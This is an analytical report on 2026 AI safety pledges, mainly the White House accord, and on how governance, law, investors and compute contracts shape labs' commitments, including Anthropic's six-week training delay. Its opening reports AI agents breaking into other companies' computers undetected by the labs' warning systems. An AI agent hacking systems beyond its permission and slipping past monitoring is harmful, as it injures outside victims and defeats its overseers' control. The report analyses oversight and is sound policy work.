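By September 2026, labs had disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) broke into other companies' computers. Sanger observed that the labs had discovered nearly all of these break-ins only afterward, despite the early-warning systems they had built over the previous few years. On 29 September, President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and published the accord.

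Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's leader attended without signing, and the Hindustan Times reported that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the chief executives of AMD and Palantir did the same. Amazon and Microsoft had made both of the earlier pledges, so their missing signatures were noticeable. No company from outside the United States signed, including the Chinese and European developers that had joined at Seoul.

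The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The bottom layer is internal controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It should pay particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure its models do not hack into other systems.

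An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team, the engineers who operate the controls and the outside auditor, and must ensure that the company deals with what they find. An engineer who discovers a fault should in principle be able to reach the directors without going through the managers responsible for launching the model.

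The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak monitoring system was working as designed. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites a similar criticism by Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, who noted that terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or proposed measure.

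Sanger says the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to raise the alarm. That is more than the four layers require, since an auditor's annual visit would satisfy them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised to give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, and concludes that the accord does not appear to go much further than frontier companies' earlier promises. The accord may have added only a small burden for those two labs, but it could demand more of a signatory that had made no such promise.

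Lawyers have also questioned how firmly the companies committed themselves. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements for the American committee that reviews foreign investment, examined the pact's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" introduce the four layers. Martin thinks no government lawyer would accept these words in a binding agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken it. The companies used "will" only for their plan to meet regularly on standards and best practices.

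His criticism is largely right, though it leaves out a firmer sentence near the end of the accord, in which the signatories declare that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A signatory would find it hard to argue later that it had only expressed an opinion. Critics can quote the sentence, but it gives no one a remedy. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports.

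It is not publicly known whether the signatories' boards approved the accord beforehand. Board approval matters more than it did in 2023 because the signatories promised work that only directors can do. A chief executive can hire an auditor, but an independent board committee needs directors willing to serve on it and a board that will give it enough authority.

The timetable the companies accepted on 3 December, set out in CNA (2026), also covers the internal controls. Each company is to announce a process for introducing them by 31 December 2026, which is also the deadline for the team and the auditor. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and the companies "will aim" to convene their board committees. As of 4 December, none of these deadlines had passed.

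The wording is weaker for the part that depends on the board. The companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor by a fixed date, both of which management can do on its own authority, but they promised only to try to convene the directors. The reason may be innocent, since it can take time to find independent directors who have suitable knowledge and are available in January. Even so, a company could miss the date without clearly breaking its word.

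The order of the deadlines could also cause difficulties, because the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor who starts early could help improve those standards, but would have less influence over them if the contract already limited the work to the company's existing controls.

### Which duties did companies keep, and what did they cost?

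Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed but not what they spent, so the cost of each promise has to be inferred from what it requires. Companies were most reliable when a promise cost little or helped their business. All sixteen joined the government consortium and described their models' capabilities. Far fewer showed that they had given outsiders access or set up controls on their own staff. In the text of their results, Wang and colleagues name Anthropic as the only company that disclosed an insider-risk programme.

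Cost doesn't explain every low score, though. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which would take a tiny part of a large lab's budget. Eight scored zero on third-party reporting, although bug bounties are fairly cheap and only work if outsiders know about them. Companies may have neglected these duties because no particular group was asking about them. The commitment to help citizens was also vague, so companies may not have known what would count.

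Provenance is a more encouraging exception. Companies that made image and audio models did well at labelling their output, though this takes real engineering work. Many of them followed the standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body, and six of the eight sat on its steering committee. With a common technical standard, each company doesn't have to invent its own, and it is easier to see which companies have adopted it. By comparison, a company that wanted to "empower" its trust and safety team had to decide for itself what that meant.

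Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to write a safety framework and to hold back models that were too risky. Writing a framework takes some staff time, and most signatories did it. Holding back a finished model could cost a lab a large part of its investment. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as Nautilus reported. This was the kind of restraint the signatories had promised, but it is difficult to know whether the pledge had any influence. OpenAI was also facing public alarm, and a lawsuit over an attack by its agents followed within days, so it had strong reasons to hold back a risky model even without the pledge.

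The accord's first deadlines also cost little to meet. An internal team may consist largely of people who already work on safety, and an auditor is comparatively cheap. The main expense comes later, if the auditor finds a serious fault and the company has to delay a release to fix it. The signatories promised to send the auditor's report to a committee of directors, but none of the four layers requires them to publish it. A lab could therefore meet every deadline without outsiders learning what its auditor found.

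## Who inside a lab can approve, block or reverse a commitment?

A chief executive signs a safety pledge with authority delegated by the board, whose members depend on whoever can elect and remove them. Mark Zuckerberg has that power at Meta, and a charitable foundation has it at OpenAI. At Anthropic, a trust fills most of the board seats and seven founders control the vote for the rest. These arrangements determine who could withdraw a company from a pledge, but they are less useful for predicting who would want to.

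### What the law allows executives and directors to do

Delaware law governs the boards of Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. It puts the board in charge of the company and lets it delegate much of the work to a chief executive through bylaws and resolutions. This delegation gives the chief executive actual authority. Chief executives also have apparent authority, so a company may have to honour a contract its board never approved if the other party reasonably believed the chief executive could make it. Courts readily accept apparent authority for everyday contracts, but expect a board vote for exceptional ones such as the sale of the main business.

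Voluntary pledges are rarely contracts, so a board that learns of one only after it is announced can disown it. Doing so would embarrass the company, but the other signatories could not usually sue for breach. The company takes on more legal risk when it advertises the pledge, because a consumer protection agency could treat a false claim about safety testing as deceptive, and misled shareholders could sue. If the company signs a contract to carry out the pledge, such as an agreement with an auditor, the other party can hold it to the terms.

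Directors have wide freedom to approve a pledge or drop it. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross carelessness, a judge will not consider whether the decision was wise.

The rule protects decisions that give up revenue. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a Chicago Cubs shareholder sued because the team's president, Philip Wrigley, would not install floodlights for night games, although every other major league team played them at home. Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the surrounding neighbourhood. An Illinois court refused to intervene because the shareholder had not shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Delaware courts apply a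 similar rule, so directors who spend an extra month testing a model could expect similar treatment.

Alphabet's directors should still connect the decision to the company's interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge held that the founders of Craigslist, a for-profit company, could not defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's economic value for shareholders. Alphabet's directors would therefore be wise to record that a serious accident, or the regulation that followed it, could cost shareholders more than the testing.

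Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion, because the law requires them to balance shareholders' returns against other interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, names two such interests: those of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute does not fix how much weight each should get. A decision by informed directors with no personal stake stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

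This duty would protect directors who accept a costly delay, but also those who abandon a pledge because they believe a careful lab can do more good at the frontier than behind it. In a listed company, only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or shares worth at least $2 million if that is less, can sue to enforce the duty. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2 per cent would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. People outside the company whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue under this duty.

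Directors must also make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious known risks. Delaware courts developed this duty in *In re Caremark* (1996). A board breaches it by setting up no system for receiving reports on such risks or by consciously ignoring the reports it gets. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Judges have since let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 Max crashes.

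The oversight duty gives a lab reason to set up a reporting line like the one in the White House accord, where auditors report to a board committee. Some directors may dislike this, because a written warning that they ignore can become evidence against them. However, a board that hears nothing about its company's main danger would be open to much the same accusation as Blue Bell's directors. The duty does little to make the safety standard itself strict. Claims succeed only where directors acted in bad faith, and they usually concern breaches of law that hurt the company, so harm to outsiders may never be considered.

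### Anthropic's trust and its founders

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in detail how Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
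| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, called the Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust has a single Class T share with no expiry date. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

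One of the trust's five seats was vacant in late October 2026. The other four belonged to Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The membership gives him some support, because the trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, but none of the four in October 2026 is best known for work on AI safety, although whoever fills the vacant seat could be.

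The trustees cannot sign a pledge or forbid one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive (*Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, NDTV Profit). But they can replace most of the directors, and a majority of the directors can dismiss the chief executive. To make Anthropic keep a commitment that its management planned to abandon, the trustees would first have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them.

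The founders' power comes from one Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct it. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A holders. New share issues cannot dilute it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's Class A holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company, which suggests the founders' Class A shares are roughly a tenth.

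In most companies, whoever holds a majority of the votes can replace the board, but Anthropic's founders cannot, because their Class F shares carry no vote on the seats that the trust fills. Those shares carry enough votes to decide elections for the remaining seats and most shareholder proposals, including any investor proposal to drop a safety pledge. Shareholders don't ordinarily vote on whether the company signs such a pledge.

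The founders' influence on safety policy therefore comes more from their jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director. His sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. KSL reported that she also sits on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent but exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies as one. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

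Under the trust's original design, a supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The designers saw this as a failsafe to protect shareholders, and made the required majority grow over time as the technology became more powerful. Critics considered the provision a weakness, and the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that investors could override the trust whenever it mattered.

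The Class F share has probably changed who could overrule the trust. If it counts in such a vote, the founders hold 50.1 per cent, so outside investors cannot reach a majority without them. But the founders' share is still short of a supermajority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares vote on specified protections, according to Popular AI. The trust's security would then depend on which side employees took in a dispute and on the exact threshold, which anyone relying on the trust should check in the company's charter.

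Class A shareholders will gain power as the founders leave. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the company takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days after the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. Class A holders would then decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so investors who wanted to end a costly safety policy could not replace all those directors at one meeting. The trust would still elect the majority of the board if it kept its Class T share.

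### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a profit-making company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation controls the Group regardless of the size of its stake because it alone can appoint the Group's directors, and it can also remove them.

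The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over this restructuring because they supervise charities and their assets. Each agreed not to oppose it in return for conditions. Delaware's conditions changed the duties of the Group's directors, who on questions of safety and security may consider only the company's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance those interests against others even when deciding whether a model is safe.

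The Foundation also kept the safety and security committee, which can require changes to OpenAI's safety measures and halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could not sit on the Group's board, but he could attend its meetings and see the information its directors received.

This veto is stronger than any that Anthropic's trustees have over a particular release, but it covers only part of what a shared commitment needs. The committee can stop a dangerous model, but management and the Group's board decide whether to sign a pledge or withdraw from one. The committee could still hold back a risky model if OpenAI abandoned a pledge to do so, but if OpenAI abandoned a pledge to share test results with rivals, the committee might have no reason to act unless safety suffered.

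The Foundation's independence was limited at first. Kolter was its only director who did not also serve on the Group's board, so the Group's directors were largely the same people who had the power to replace them. The Delaware conditions required the Foundation to have at least two directors from outside the Group's board, including Kolter, within a year, though two would still be a small minority.

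The attorneys general are an extra safeguard because OpenAI cannot change its 2025 agreement with them without their consent. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement mattered little, since the Foundation keeps its mandate and veto on safety. He was more worried about a stock market listing. If OpenAI's structure lowered the price investors would pay, he thought the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Both attorneys general are elected, so their successors may view the agreement differently.

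### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, two years before the restructuring, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their strongest formal power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said that he had not been consistently candid with them. The dismissal did not last, although on paper nobody inside or outside the company could overrule the directors. Shareholders could not vote them out, and they had no duty to increase profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains.

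Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, it had offered to employ him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, along with any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many owned valuable equity, which would have been worth little if most of the staff had left. Venture investors also pressed for Altman's return, and he was back as chief executive after five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

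The directors kept their legal right to dismiss Altman, but it was of little use because the staff could leave together for a single employer that was ready to hire them and had the computing power to continue their work. The directors also explained little about their reasons, so employees had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. If the board had given evidence of a specific danger, it might have persuaded some of them to stay.

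The crisis is an imperfect test of a safety veto. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for a new board, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also far more drastic than delaying one model. Staff who would leave over Altman's dismissal might tolerate a few weeks of extra testing, particularly if the safety committee had a written mandate and staff expected the model to be released afterwards. A veto over individual releases should therefore be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, although a committee that repeatedly blocked products could provoke a similar revolt.

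Anthropic's investors and customers asked at the time whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening. The company's spokesperson stressed that the trust could not remove the chief executive. However, the directors elected by the trustees could still vote for a sudden dismissal.

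If they did, Anthropic's chief executive would start in a stronger position than Altman did. Altman had no special votes, whereas Anthropic's founders have a majority on general matters and, if Mowshowitz is right, could overrule the trust with the employees' support. The OpenAI staff letter suggests that employees may well side with the leaders they work for. A trust that acted against united founders would therefore face a formal challenge and possibly a walkout. It would have a better chance if the founders were divided, since it takes four of them to direct the Class F share.

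### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders often keep control when a technology company lists its shares. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders usually keep control by holding shares with ten votes each, while the public holds shares with one vote or none. Alphabet and Meta both use this structure.

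Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over 51 per cent of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but neither has a majority alone. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, can commit the company to a pledge within the limits the board sets. Page and Brin could reverse his decision over the board's objection only by acting together to elect different directors. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Alphabet's frontier models, has no separate trustees. Its leaders spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without it.

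Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and holds about 61 per cent of its votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. As chief executive he can sign a pledge, and as controlling shareholder he can remove directors who object. Outside shareholders may put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, but cannot pass one he opposes. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety this way, but Meta resisted and they could not force it to act. The issue turned out to be a real financial risk for the company, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

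Elon Musk has even greater control over xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. Before SpaceX listed on the stock market, he held about 42 per cent of its equity and 79 per cent of its votes, according to regulatory filings. The Straits Times reported that the listing concentrated power with him. SpaceX is a Texas company, so the Delaware cases do not govern its board directly, though Texas has its own business judgment rule.

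The directors of these three companies still have legal duties, and they can resign or refuse to approve decisions. A controller who removed directors for insisting on a legally required safety report would create evidence for a lawsuit. But under the companies' published structures, no one has independent power over safety like the power OpenAI's committee has over releases.

### Does concentrated control make a lab quicker to sign and quicker to leave?

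Veto-player theory suggests that who controls a lab should affect its decisions on commitments, because a founder with a majority needs almost nobody's consent, while independent trustees add another group that may refuse. The trustees make a difference only if they disagree with the founder and have a vote on the decision.

There is little evidence that concentrated control speeds signing. All five labs signed the White House accord on the same day, whatever their structures, which is unsurprising because signing required so little of them. Safety frameworks took more work, and the labs controlled by a single founder were slower to produce them than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta published its framework only at the Seoul deadline, and xAI did not replace its draft with a final version until August 2025.

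Concentrated control can also produce a quick refusal. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. Zuckerberg and Musk did not need long internal negotiations to decide, which helped the code only to the extent that they agreed with it.

There is better evidence that concentrated control lets a company abandon a commitment faster. xAI was founded in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, though few people outside the company knew until the following year. OpenAI's restructuring was much slower. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. By May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed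 the restructuring that October. People with independent power to object delayed the change and altered its terms, though the decisive ones were state officials, not trustees.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's promise to pause development, and the company's trust did not prevent it. Under the 2024 version of that policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust, but the trustees had no vote. The case shows that the power to choose directors is a poor substitute for a direct say when those directors agree with management. It doesn't show that independent trustees are useless, because these trustees had no veto over the decision.

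A small, united group can also adopt a costly safety measure quickly. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's filing of 26 October to mean that the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week delay, which Anthropic undertook alone. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic had warned investors in the filing that its public purpose might lead it to delay or give up opportunities. That warning would make it harder for investors to claim that the delay had misled them. Founders who can make such a decision in five weeks could presumably reverse it about as fast.

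Five companies and a handful of exits are too few to separate the effect of a company's structure from the wishes of the people who chose it, since founders who care about safety are more likely to create a trust. The cases do suggest that a lab that wants others to rely on its promise should give independent trustees a vote specifically on withdrawal, so that they could slow an exit without slowing the decision to join.

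| Company | Who controls the votes or the board | Who can commit it | Who can release it from a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects most directors; the Founder LLC has 50.1% of general votes | The chief executive, unless the board objects | The board. The trust can replace most directors but cannot decide for them |
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints and removes all the Group's directors | The chief executive or another authorised officer, unless the Group's board objects | The Group's board, which the Foundation can replace. The safety committee could still halt a model |
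| Alphabet | Page and Brin together have a little over 51% | The chief executive, unless the board objects | The board, or Page and Brin together by replacing it |
| Meta | Zuckerberg has about 61% | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who can replace directors who object |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk had about 79% before the listing | Musk | Musk, who can replace directors who object |

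## How do investors, suppliers and employees affect the decision?

Most of a lab's investors, suppliers and employees can influence its safety commitments by withholding money, chips or labour, but they cannot veto them. Anthropic is the most useful case because it had to disclose its main contracts and risks before it listed its shares, and it announced its six-week training delay soon afterwards.

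### Consent rights and leverage

Investors' contractual consent rights rarely cover safety pledges. Investors could use these rights against a pledge only indirectly, for example by refusing to approve a new class of shares that a lab had to issue to survive a long delay. Most of these rights end when a company goes public, because the investors' preferred shares then convert into ordinary ones.

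Amazon has almost no formal power over Anthropic but a great deal of leverage. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, but its shares carry no votes and it has no board seat or observer. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, and it depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reach many of its customers. Those three relationships brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. All three companies also develop rival models, and Anthropic warned in a draft of its filing that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*).

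A supplier that uses its leverage may also hurt itself. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents chips to Anthropic under contracts that either side can cancel from early 2027. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that SpaceX earned 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If SpaceX threatened to cut Anthropic off over a safety pledge, it would risk losing about a third of its revenue. The threat would be more credible if SpaceX could use the chips itself or quickly find another customer.

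### The need for new capital

Investors have the most leverage just before a lab needs money, when they can refuse to buy shares or offer a lower price. Once they own shares, they can usually only sell them to somebody else. Anthropic's share sale initially raised $81.3 billion, and the total rose to $93.5 billion when the underwriters used an option to buy more shares (The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026)). Part of this went to existing shareholders. But Anthropic had also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)).

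UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines even before the listing. The company therefore had no urgent need to ask investors for more when Amodei announced the delay. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it may list in 2027, and its directors have to consider how a costly commitment would look to prospective shareholders.

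Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on how fast it grows. Amazon has agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a milestone for computing capacity. A pledge to limit computing capacity could prevent Anthropic from reaching these milestones, but delaying one training run would not necessarily do so, since Anthropic could keep adding chips in the meantime.

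Anthropic doesn't need Broadcom's consent to slow down, but Broadcom's financing terms would penalise it if slowing down reduced its revenue far enough. Anthropic may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, debt that the holder can exchange for shares, to cover payments on leased equipment. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent, which would cost about $1.7 billion more a year on the full $42 billion. The notes could also then convert at 85 per cent of the market price, so each $85 of debt would buy $100 of shares at other shareholders' expense.

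### Fixed payments for computing capacity

In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045. Many of these costs are fixed, but customers pay mainly for what they use. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that slower growth could therefore strain its finances and increase the risk of default.

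Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how a fixed bill can make a delay expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026 (Hindustan Times). If a lab with this monthly bill postponed a training run for six weeks (about 1.4 months) and left all the chips idle, it would spend about $4.3 billion on capacity it did not use. That cost would fall in proportion to the share of chips the lab used for other work.

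| Length of delay | All capacity idle | Half idle | One-tenth idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $4.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Three months | $9.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Six months | $18.6 billion | $9.3 billion | $1.9 billion |

Anthropic probably kept much of its computing capacity in use during the delay. It manages that capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has had more demand from customers than it could serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, so it had considerable research capacity to redirect. A short delay could raise revenue for a few weeks if paying customers used chips that would otherwise have trained a model. SpaceX was still delivering capacity when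 the delay began, so the bill was probably below $3.1 billion a month at first.

Anthropic could not have avoided the rent by cancelling its SpaceX contracts. Their initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the earliest possible end dates are in late April and late June. Anthropic mostly cannot cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft unless the supplier commits a serious breach. Those suppliers have some reason to tolerate a delay, because Anthropic owes them the agreed minimum whether or not it uses the chips.

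A $4.3 billion computing bill is only about 3 per cent of the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available in September. Losing customers could cost far more. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. If rivals accept the same delay, customers have fewer newer models to switch to. But a shared delay doesn't reduce the computing bill, and it could make spare capacity harder to rent out if several labs had idle chips at once.

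### The share price after listing

A fall in the share price cannot remove Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money, and the shares it pays its staff would be worth less. Executives would also lose wealth, although Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold shares worth more than $280 million by the day after the listing (The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*).

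The offer price was $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day 17 per cent above the offer price. By 24 November they were trading at $82.78, during a wider fall in technology shares. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay, they rose more than 10 per cent, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

The rise in the share price does not establish that investors welcomed the delay. The shares had fallen sharply the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors may also have been responding to a Reuters report that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, or to the proposals for new laws that appeared alongside the delay in Amodei's essay. To estimate the effect of an announcement, researchers normally compare a share's movement with what they would expect from its past relationship to the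 market. Anthropic had been listed for only six full or partial trading days before the announcement, too few for a reliable comparison.

In September, by contrast, AI shares fell sharply after Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call to slow development, according to Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. That call concerned the whole industry, while the November delay affected one company, but other news could have moved prices in either case. The November rise shows only that a listed lab could announce a six-week delay without its share price immediately collapsing.

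Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build its successors, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and investors' demands for rapid releases. This is plausible, but the article names no investor who asked for the shorter wait, and Anthropic could have had technical or competitive reasons for choosing it.

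### What investors learn about safety, and when they can sue

Anthropic told investors that safety may cost them money. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in a draft, the company called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear. It had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, but did not disclose how much it spent on safety research. In the public filing, quoted by Yeni Şafak, it added that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints".

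Mowshowitz read the draft filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, and also thinks the company understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic had reason to avoid frightening investors, but the draft also included its belief that the market would reward trustworthy AI. If that belief is correct, investors have a reason to support safety commitments even when rivals refuse them.

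Securities law makes it riskier for a company to quietly abandon a safety practice it has described to investors. American law prohibits companies from misleading investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For most later statements, shareholders must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

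A lab that sincerely promised to test every model does not commit fraud merely by openly withdrawing the promise later, because the original statement may have been true when it was made. It runs a legal risk if it stops testing but keeps telling investors that it tests. Securities law therefore does more to reveal that a lab has abandoned a commitment than to prevent it from doing so. This still matters when several labs have made the same commitment and need to know whether the others are keeping it.

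Companies can weaken this protection by warning investors about what might go wrong. Nearly a third of Anthropic's filing is about risks, including a warning that the company's own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A company that has clearly said it may change its safety policy can later argue that investors knew this. Congress gave listed companies additional legal protection for their forecasts if they include meaningful warnings. It excluded initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar principle to them.

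Warnings to investors protect a company less when the problem has already occurred. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a claim that Alphabet discovered a flaw that had exposed Google+ users' data, then told investors its risks had not materially changed. A lab that had already stopped its outside evaluations would face a similar difficulty if it warned investors only that it might stop them.

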